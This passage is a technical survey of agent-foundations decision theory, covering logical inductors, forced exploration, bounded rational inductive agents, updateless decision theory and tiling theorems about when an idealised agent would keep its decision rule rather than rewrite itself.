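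This trick is even harder for agents that act on proofs. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box if it can prove that the agent will take only that box. The predictor reasons in Peano arithmetic plus the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while the agent reasons in plain Peano arithmetic but has much more time. An agent that always stopped thinking early could see that its choice would be easy to prove, take only that box and get the money. An agent that decides when to stop needs a moment early enough for the predictor to prove its choice and late enough for the agent to check that the predictor's proofs can be trusted. Demski thinks that a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes such a moment very unlikely. He expects a logical inductor to have such a moment, because it can learn from experience to trust the stronger system within limits.

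Policy selection therefore supplies evidence, and a predictor that can repeat the early stage's calculation can foresee the agent's policy. The policy can still be to randomise, as the agent needs to do in games like matching pennies, and the predictor would then foresee the policy but not the action.

Troll Bridge remains unsolved. Demski sketches a version of the Löbian argument that applies to policy selection, though he hasn't checked it in detail. In his sketch, however slowly f grows, the early stage eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad, and the agent then stops crossing except when it explores.

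Demski expects that the agent could be made to keep its policy. A policy that would rather hand control to another program of similar speed can instead use the inductor's beliefs about what that program would do and do the same, much as Diffractor's copying assumption allows. But the agent is then stuck with the policy its early stage chose, and Demski wants the agent to be able to keep thinking about which policy to use. His argument also doesn't protect exploration in the early stage, because an agent with accurate estimates would still expect to gain by dropping it.

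### Testing an agent's beliefs about what it won't do

The early stage's estimates are usable for every policy because they are made without information about what the agent will do. The late stage has more information about the world, but also about what the agent will do, which makes its estimates for other actions unreliable. Ideally, an agent would combine the late stage's information about the world with the early stage's lack of information about the agent's choice. Nisan Stiennon designed a framework for studying whether an agent can do this, in which the successful agents are those with good counterfactuals.

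In this framework the agent outputs, for each available action, a probability distribution over the utility that action would bring. A fixed procedure then chooses the action. On most rounds it takes the one whose distribution has the highest mean, and on a fraction ε of rounds it takes one at random. The agent knows in advance how it behaves on average, including how often it takes each action. It also receives an observation, from which it may learn about the world and, in the most interesting cases, whether this is an exploration round.

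Suppose action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays 1 on 30 percent of rounds and 0 on the rest. The observation reveals B's payoff and whether the agent will explore. An agent that ignores the observation can estimate each action's value from the exploration rounds. It values B at 0.3, so it takes A on ordinary rounds and gets 0.5. An agent that uses the observation well takes B when B pays 1 and A otherwise, and averages 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

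Conditioning on the observation, which is the obvious way to use it, can bring back the original problem. Once the agent knows that it won't explore, any action it is sure to reject has probability zero, so the agent's estimate for that action has no basis. If it assumes that B yields 0, it always takes A on ordinary rounds and gets exactly the 0.5 it predicted. Stiennon scores an agent on both the utility it gets and the accuracy of its distribution for the action taken. This agent would pass on accuracy but get 0.15 less utility than is available.

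In this framework, the evidence still comes from exploration, which the agent can't remove because the procedure that carries it out isn't part of the agent. The agent also can't choose a successor, so the framework doesn't address whether it would want to keep exploring. Whether a predictor can foresee the exploration depends on the decision problem. The framework doesn't include an optimal agent, but Stiennon planned to define one for it and then carry the solution over to logical inductors.

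One commenter objected to building in exploration. The commenter argued that trying bad options makes sense when the information is useful later, but not when doing so serves only to make a single decision well defined. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, and in the commenter's view a good theory should rely on that uncertainty instead. Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack but thought the choice between it and other sources of uncertainty was a separate question.

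A few months earlier he had tried to solve the problem directly, by letting the late stage use its knowledge after filtering out anything that revealed the agent's action. He has since added a notice to the start of that proposal, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, saying that it "has major flaws". He explains that the theorem and examples don't work with the construction as written, and that too much depends on choosing the right information for the agent to use.

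### Traders that predict the result of each action

*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* (Benson-Tilsen) modifies a logical inductor, also called a Garrabrant inductor, so that each trader takes a possible action as input and outputs the bets it would make if the agent took that action. The agent runs the market once for each action, so it gets a separate list of prices for each instead of conditioning on a single list. It then takes the action whose list gives the highest expected utility.

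The scheme doesn't divide by an action's probability, so small errors aren't magnified when that probability is low. Even an action that the agent is certain to reject has a price list and a well-defined estimate. The scheme also avoids the question of what follows from a false mathematical statement, because the traders receive the action as an input and the market doesn't have to condition on a sentence about it.

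The scheme scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Each day, only the price list for the chosen action goes into the history, and the limits on traders' later bets depend on how their bets for chosen actions turned out. The sequence of price lists for chosen actions is a logical inductor, but no similar result holds for the price lists for untaken actions.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the wealthy trader can still keep the estimate for the ten near 0, because the bets it makes when the input is the ten never settle. Benson-Tilsen says the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline.

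The traders make predictions about untaken actions, but the scheme provides no evidence to check them against. Because the scheme has no exploration, it avoids two problems: a predictor could fail to predict the exploration, and the agent could remove it. Adding forced exploration would provide the evidence but introduce both problems. Even without exploration, the agent might not keep its own rule, since it could foresee its false belief about the ten when choosing a successor.

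### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, requires an agent to test any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects to get. The agent doesn't need to estimate the reward an untaken action would have produced, and the theory doesn't define such rewards.

On each round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward, rₜ, between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward, hₜ, on every round. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds on which the agent tested it, so the record falls whenever a test yields less than the promised reward.

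A bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) is defined relative to a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a sufficiently fast program can compute, and must satisfy two conditions.

- It doesn't overestimate. The average of its estimate minus its reward, over all rounds so far, eventually stays below any positive number.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. Either the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on only finitely many rounds, or its record, on the rounds when it does so, falls without limit.

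An agent stuck on the five-dollar bill estimates 0.5 and gets 0.5, so it doesn't overestimate. But it fails the second condition, because the hypothesis "take the ten, promise 1" promises more on every round and the agent has never tested it. Each test would give the promised reward of 1, so the record would stay at zero however many tests the agent ran. An agent that meets the second condition can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely many times, and its estimate has to be 1 on all other rounds. Since it also can't overestimate in the long run, its average reward has to approach 1, so it takes the ten on nearly every round.

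The main guarantee generalises this argument. Suppose that on each round a fast program can identify an option and a number Lₜ such that the option gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ. This assumption concerns only what happens when the agent takes the option, so the guarantee also holds when the environment responds to the agent.

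For example, suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise, so the agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second. No agent can know both rewards and always take the larger, because whichever option it takes has the smaller reward. A BRIA learns to take the first option on nearly every round.

A similar result covers payoffs that are fixed but too hard to compute. Suppose one option pays a distant binary digit of π and the other pays 0.4. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, a hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit, with a promised payoff of 0.49, beats its promise by about 0.01 per test on average. Its record keeps improving, so the agent has to raise its estimate to at least 0.49. The same applies to promised payoffs of 0.499 and 0.4999, so the agent eventually averages at least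 0.5, which it can do only by betting on the digit almost every time.

### How an agent can run the tests

The existence proof builds a BRIA with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. Its total allowance grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost everything will eventually be able to bid again. The combined allowance of all hypotheses per round shrinks to zero on average, which keeps the agent from overestimating in the long run.

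A hypothesis that keeps its promises needs to win only once or twice to establish itself. If "take the ten, promise 1" has only 0.6 and wins by bidding it, it collects 1 and can then bid 1 forever. But the first win can take a long time. In the proof's example allowance, the hypothesis at place i on the list gets 1/(n·i²) on round n. Suppose "take the five, promise 0.5" is first on the list, so any rival has to save more than 0.5 to outbid it. If "take the ten, promise 1" is second and no other hypothesis interferes, it has enough after four rounds. If it is tenth, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

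Replacing 1/n with 1/√n also satisfies the proof's conditions and cuts the wait for the tenth hypothesis to about 660 rounds. However, the larger allowance raises the limit on the agent's total overestimation over a million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300. The theory doesn't show which allowance is better, because its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Why promises replace random trials

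An agent could instead try several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward. This can fail if it tries them in different circumstances. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list each round and receives that number as its reward. One policy always picks the largest number. The other picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent tries the first policy only when the list is 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only when it is 0.6 and 0.9, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better.

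A randomised trial removes this bias, but it needs a source of randomness that is independent of the environment. Any deterministic rule for assigning the tests gives biased results in some environment.

The agent tests a hypothesis by comparing the reward in a round with the reward the hypothesis promised for that round. Rounds don't need to be comparable, because the test never compares rewards that different policies earned in different rounds. The hypothesis "pick the largest, promise the largest" promises 0.4 on the first list and 0.9 on the second, and earns exactly those rewards. Its record is zero whichever rounds the agent chooses for testing, so the agent can never justify rejecting it.

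Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer concede that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they object to a theory of rational choice that requires it. Agents that randomise can aim for low regret, the gap between their rewards and what another choice would have earned, but in one Newcomb-like problem the strategy with no regret earns 0.25 a round and the best strategy earns 0.75. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA, so the two approaches may be more similar than they seem.

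### Would an agent keep testing?

Testing promises gives the agent evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid, because it has to take those actions to test them. Suppose taking the ten yields 0.9 instead of 1. The hypothesis "take the five, promise 1" then promises more than the agent's estimate on nearly every round, so the agent has to keep testing it forever. A similar hypothesis can force the agent to keep testing any other bad action, including one that ruins all later rounds. A BRIA therefore also faces the conflict between safety and endless exploration.

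The tests can become very rare. In the auction, once the agent is bidding 0.9 for the ten, each win for "take the five, promise 1" loses at least 0.4. If this hypothesis is first on the list, its allowance over the first million rounds is about 14, which is enough for roughly 35 such tests.

Because the auction is deterministic, the agent's tests need not be hidden from predictors. No program within the hypotheses' time limit can compute a BRIA's choices. If one could, a hypothesis could always recommend an option that the agent was about to reject and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. But a BRIA needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses, so a predictor with that much time can foresee every test.

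Foreseeable choices can support cooperation. When two BRIAs play a game repeatedly, they can settle close to any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes nearly constant cooperation, whereas some standard learning methods always end up defecting. The theorem shows that some pairs of BRIAs cooperate this way, but it doesn't guarantee that every pair will.

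It's less clear that a BRIA would choose another BRIA as its successor. The definition of a BRIA concerns only the current round's reward, not effects on later rounds, so it doesn't cover the choice of a successor. If a BRIA did rank successors by accurate estimates, the argument against forced exploration would also seem to apply to its tests. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* nevertheless bases a tiling argument on these agents, and one version requires them to explore.

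## Updateless tiling theorems: assuming good estimates or requiring exploration

An agent can improve its estimates by exploring and by testing promises. Garrabrant's post on logical inductors also describes a problem in which better estimates don't help, because an agent that knows exactly what each action yields would still want to replace itself.

### A bit that the predictor doesn't know

On round n, a fair coin sets a bit bₙ to 0 or 1. The agent learns the bit before it acts. A much more powerful predictor learns it only long afterwards, but knows how the agent would act on either value, even when the agent is exploring. The agent again takes the five or the ten, and Garrabrant defines its utility as

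Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000,

where Qₙ is the predictor's probability. The large reward is available only when the bit is 1, and it depends on what the predictor thinks the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. If the predictor is right about the agent, three possible habits pay as follows.

| Habit | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
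| Always take the five | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the five on 0 and the ten on 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

Once the agent knows the bit, the ten is always worth 0.005 more than the five. If the bit is 0, there is no large reward. If it is 1, the large reward depends on a case that isn't happening, and the agent's present action can't change it. An agent that follows the basic rule therefore learns to take the ten every time and averages 0.010. Exploration only confirms that the ten is worth more. Removing the exploration clause wouldn't help either, because an agent with correct estimates takes the ten for the same reason.

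Before it learns the bit, the agent can foresee that it will take the ten either way. Committing to the five would raise its expected utility from 0.010 to 0.055, so it would install a successor that always takes the five. The basic rule therefore fails to tile here, with or without exploration.

The agent's private information causes the problem. If neither side knew the bit, the five would be worth 0.055 on average and the ten 0.010, and the agent would learn to take the five. (Garrabrant writes that it would settle on the ten, presumably a slip, since he has just explained that the predictor rewards exploring the five.) He compares the problem to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer questions only when they have something to hide reveals this by refusing, so it can help to refuse even when there is no secret. Poker players face the same problem when they decide how to bet on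 a weak hand.

### Choosing as if before the news

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with counterfactual mugging, using a fair coin in place of the calculation. The predictor asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it gives $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. Before the flip, the policy of paying has an expected value of (100 − 10) / 2 = $45 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

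Let π be the agent's policy, which assigns an action to every observation o, and let E be an estimate made with the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately:

π(o) = the action a with the highest E(U | π(o) = a).

UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π = the policy p with the highest E(U | π = p).

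Either version can solve the hidden-bit problem. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent expects to take the ten when the bit is 1. When it sees a 0, it estimates 0.0575 for taking the five and 0.010 for taking the ten, so it takes the five.

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button, forgets the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of choosing red on the other occasion, the expected value is $4 for red and $2 for green, so UDT 1.0 chooses red. UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and chooses green both times.

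Logical inductors don't fit either version easily. Garrabrant notes that their beliefs don't come from a prior the agent can return to. An inductor's earliest prices may be almost arbitrary, so the commitments it would have made on day 1 are a poor guide to what it should do.

### A theorem for agents that choose one action at a time

UDT 1.1 tiles because, in a fair environment, every policy that includes a self-modification is worth the same as a policy that behaves identically without one. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict. They want results that satisfy what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that can't foresee its successor's actions.

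UDT 1.0 comes closer, since it makes each decision only after the observation arrives. Demski and colleagues' main theorem is that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes what the agent does at exactly one other observation, and it can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the forced action anyway.
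- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "whichever action belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair it can name.
- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the action that looks best by itself at the other observation also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which actions this leads to.

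Let q be the other observation. Let E[a] be the estimated utility if the agent does a at o, and E[a, c] the estimate if it also does c at q. Suppose a self-modifying action m at o would force the action f at q, and let m′ be the action of pretending to do m. The proof is a chain of estimates, none lower than the one before it.

1. By fairness, E[m] = E[m′, f].
2. Since m′ modifies nothing, this is at most the highest E[a, f] for any non-modifying action a.
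3. That is at most the highest E[a, c] for any pair of a non-modifying action a and an action c.
4. By faith in joint argmax, that is at most the highest E[a, "whichever action belongs to the best pair"].
5. By action coordination, this equals the highest E[a, "whichever action looks best at q"].
6. The agent already knows that it will take whichever action looks best at q, so this equals the highest E[a].

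The modification is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent's code alone.

The hidden-bit problem shows how the chain works. Let o be the morning before the agent learns the bit, and let q be the moment it sees a 0. Assume the agent takes the ten if it sees a 1. A patch that makes it take the five on seeing a 0 is worth 0.0575. A UDT 1.0 agent would take the five at q anyway, so leaving its code alone is also worth 0.0575. An agent that updates on the bit would take the ten at q, so leaving its code alone is worth only 0.010, and it installs the patch.

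### Estimates for actions the agent never takes

The chain relies on estimates for all pairs of actions. If the agent has ten actions at each observation, there are 100 pairs, and a fixed policy produces only one of them. The other 99 estimates are for pairs the agent won't choose, and the theorem assumes a probability distribution that already supplies them.

If the agent knew its own policy, these conditions would have probability zero. Demski and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent be uncertain about what it will do. But the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, and a reasoner that could carry out every calculation would work out its actions from that. The theorem therefore suits an agent that knows its decision rule but hasn't finished calculating what the rule recommends.

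Faith in joint argmax is a strong requirement for such an agent. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. Suppose the agent rates a particular knight move at 0.9 but expects only 0.7 from "whichever move I end up choosing", because that is how its games usually go. It would then rather rewrite itself to force the knight move than leave the choice to its later self. The assumption rules this out by requiring an estimate of at least 0.9 for the unspecified move.

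An estimate that is too high also satisfies the assumption, so an agent may keep its decision rule because it always overrates its later choices.

The theorem doesn't require the other estimates to be true either. Suppose the agent faces the ordinary 5-and-10 problem at q, and it wrongly rates the ten at 0.01 and correctly rates the five at 0.5. By fairness, it also assigns 0.01 to a patch that would force it to take the ten, so it keeps its code and takes the five. All five assumptions can hold in this case, and the agent tiles with a spurious counterfactual. If it realised that the patch would bring 1, fairness would fail and it would install the patch. Tiling is good for the agent here only if its estimates for untaken actions are already sound.

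Forced exploration could improve those estimates, but it would make the last assumption false. Suppose an exploration clause makes the agent in the hidden-bit problem take the ten at q on one percent of rounds. Leaving its code alone is then worth about 0.0570 instead of 0.0575, so the agent strictly prefers a patch that always takes the five. Diffractor found this conflict between needing exploration and needing its absence in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018).

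Demski and colleagues point out another weakness in the proof. Line 4 contains the agent's estimates of its own estimates, and probability theory limits such self-reference. Paul Christiano and others proposed a way to handle it in 2013, but no real computer could run their system.

### Conjectures for logical inductors

Demski and colleagues would like to replace the ideal probability distribution with a logical inductor, whose self-trust theorem is about estimates of its own estimates. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto worked out extra conditions on inductors that allow a version of UDT. By Demski's account, that version isn't very good, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

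The first difficulty is that the inductor's early beliefs are poor. An updateless agent shouldn't stick to them when later calculations give it better information, unless it has a reason to ignore that information. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. All biases are equally likely, and the predictor shows the agent some practice flips first.

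If the predictor asks what this agent would have done *after the same practice flips*, the agent should pay only if it now puts the probability of heads below 10/11. After 15 heads in 20 flips, it puts this probability at 16/22, so paying gains $20 on average. After 20 heads in 20 flips, the probability is 21/22, and paying loses $5 on average. If the predictor instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the agent should ignore the practice flips and pay, as it would with a fair coin. UDT 1.1 makes the right choice in both versions, using the evidence exactly when the predictor does. Demski and colleagues want an inductor that treats the results of its own calculations the same way, but don't yet know how to build one.

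Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an observation. An agent that learns by calculating changes its beliefs without seeing anything new, so Demski and colleagues treat its complete list of prices as the observation. But an inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence listing all of that day's prices is longer than any sentence it prices. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished construction, Bayesian logical induction, extends the inductor's beliefs to these long sentences.

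UDT also needs sensible estimates conditional on actions described by such long sentences. Demski and colleagues suggest requiring that the estimates for two quantities add up to the estimate for their sum. Soto suggests that an inductor that believes a claim about every number should believe it about each particular number, however long the sentence stating it. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these conditions would make UDT 1.0 work with logical inductors and lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

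### Letting the error shrink on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 note on a personal website, tries to prove such a theorem. It has not been peer reviewed. The site's home page gives its owner's name only as Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, since Ed lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" and Kapelko (2025) wrote *Cyclic Ablation*.

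Ed weakens faith in joint argmax by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to some amount d. (Ed calls this amount ε, but it is unrelated to the exploration rate.) The error enters at line 4 of the chain and the remaining lines don't increase it, so the agent prefers a modification by at most d. This step is sound, but it isn't enough by itself, because any positive preference gives the agent a reason to modify itself.

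To shrink the error, Ed has the agent face the same choice repeatedly and learn as a BRIA, the agent from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that tests promises of reward. For each pair of actions, one hypothesis recommends the pair and promises slightly less than its true average reward. Each pair earns at least the promised reward on average, so the agent's average reward approaches that of the best pair, and its average loss from choosing other pairs tends to zero. If the best pair's average reward is at least 0.05 higher than any other's and the average loss has fallen to 0.001, the agent has chosen another pair on at most two percent of rounds.

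Nobody knows the true averages in advance, so for this argument the list of hypotheses has to include a range of promises for each pair, some of them too high. The drawback is that a BRIA never stops testing such promises, so the agent explores every inferior pair infinitely often, even before Ed adds any obligation to explore.

The proofs also assume that a program can compute the agent's chosen pair on each round within a fixed time budget. This is generally impossible for a BRIA that covers every hypothesis computable within that budget, so Ed's agent has to consider a narrower class of hypotheses.

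The loss that shrinks also differs slightly from the error in line 4. The loss is the difference between the rewards of the best pair and the chosen pair, while the error concerns what the agent *expects* from its later choice. To connect them, Ed requires the inductor to satisfy the minimal condition for rationality. On any infinite set of rounds that a program within the time budget can pick out, the inductor's probabilities must match how often the events occur, and the rewards for each pair must average out to the pair's true value. The condition applies only to sentences that matter to the decision, such as which pair the agent chooses, what it earns and which of two pairs is worth more.

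Ed argues that, given the other assumptions, this condition is both sufficient and necessary for the average preference for self-modification to vanish. The argument for necessity doesn't work. If every pair yielded 0.1 more than its stated value, the condition would fail, but the agent's comparisons between pairs would be the same. For the part about probabilities, Ed shows that an inductor that violates it can be exploited. This means that a logical inductor meets that part of the condition, but it doesn't show that tiling would fail without it.

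Ed also claims that the agent needs no separate assumption of self-trust, because it values its whole policy, including its later choices, using the prices of a single round. The agent therefore doesn't face the question self-trust was meant to answer, which is whether to trust a later self that has had more time to think. Ed leaves open how to handle a successor with its own inductor.

### When one choice is evidence about another

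Ed's first version needs two more assumptions to secure action coordination. One action at o must be the best whatever the agent does at q. And what the agent does at o must give no evidence about what it does at q. Ed gives an example of what goes wrong without this independence:

| Action at o | With first action at q | With second action at q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

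X is better than Y in both columns. But suppose that if the agent takes X, it is certain to take the second action at q, and if it takes Y, it is certain to take the first. Then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8, so the agent takes Y, and the best pair of actions available to it doesn't include X.

Ed proposes two ways to drop independence. The first accepts bounded optimality and requires only that the action the agent takes at o be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent does at q. The agent then chooses the best arrangement that meets this requirement, so it may miss a better one that doesn't. The tiling result covers only arrangements that meet the requirement.

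The requirement still excludes many self-coordination problems. With the red and green buttons, each color is best paired with itself, so no choice meets the requirement. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the agent, even if it always presses green.

The proof also has a gap for untaken actions. Ed has to show that the agent's estimate for each action at q equals the best that any action at o could achieve alongside it. The proof establishes this only for actions at q that have positive probability, but then uses it for all of them. Because the proof also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic, only one action at q has positive probability. The estimate for every other action is conditional on something that never happens. The independence assumption stipulated these values, so dropping it leaves them undefined.

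### An obligation to explore

Ed's other proposal is to make the agent explore. Ed calls this a GLIE commitment, after the reinforcement learning term "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent takes every pair of actions infinitely often, but the share of rounds it spends exploring tends to zero. It learns the true value of every pair by trying it. The proposal requires neither independence nor an action that is always best. The agent's average loss tends to zero, and since fairness implies that no modification can be worth more than the best pair, its average preference for modifying itself also tends to zero.

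Fairness also lets the agent learn what a rewrite is worth without carrying it out, because a modification is worth the same as pretending to modify and then taking the forced action. For rewrites that change a single decision, this avoids the problem that an agent can't undo a permanent change after trying it.

The result depends on each pair having a fixed average reward. This excludes Garrabrant's earlier problem with a weak predictor, in which the payoff for taking the five changes with the agent's habits. The agent must also be able to survive every pair, since it tries each one infinitely often. As Ed points out, the method does not help an agent that chooses only once.

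This theorem forces the agent to explore. The proof assumes the agent's commitment to try inferior pairs, however confident it has become that they are inferior. Ed describes this commitment as an agreement the agent makes with itself, but the agent never compares keeping it with dropping it.

The theorem doesn't show that the agent would keep the commitment either. Limited self-modification allows only rewrites that change one decision, so it doesn't cover dropping the commitment, which would change the agent's behaviour on infinitely many rounds. One-decision rewrites could together have the same effect, since the theorem limits only the *average* preference for modification. Suppose the agent takes an inferior pair on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and loses 0.5 each time. Over the first million rounds it explores 20 times and loses 10, or 0.00001 a round, which is consistent with the theorem.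 But on each of those 20 rounds, the proof's bound on the preference is 0.5. An agent that can foresee the schedule could gain 0.5 by rewriting that one decision. If it did so every time, it would never explore and would no longer be guaranteed to learn the value of every pair.

Whether the agent would install those patches depends on how it adds up its rewards. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, a total loss that grows this slowly doesn't lower that average, and the agent keeps the commitment as long as it breaks ties in favor of its existing rule. If it cares about the sum, each patch is worth 0.5, so it has a reason to install them all.
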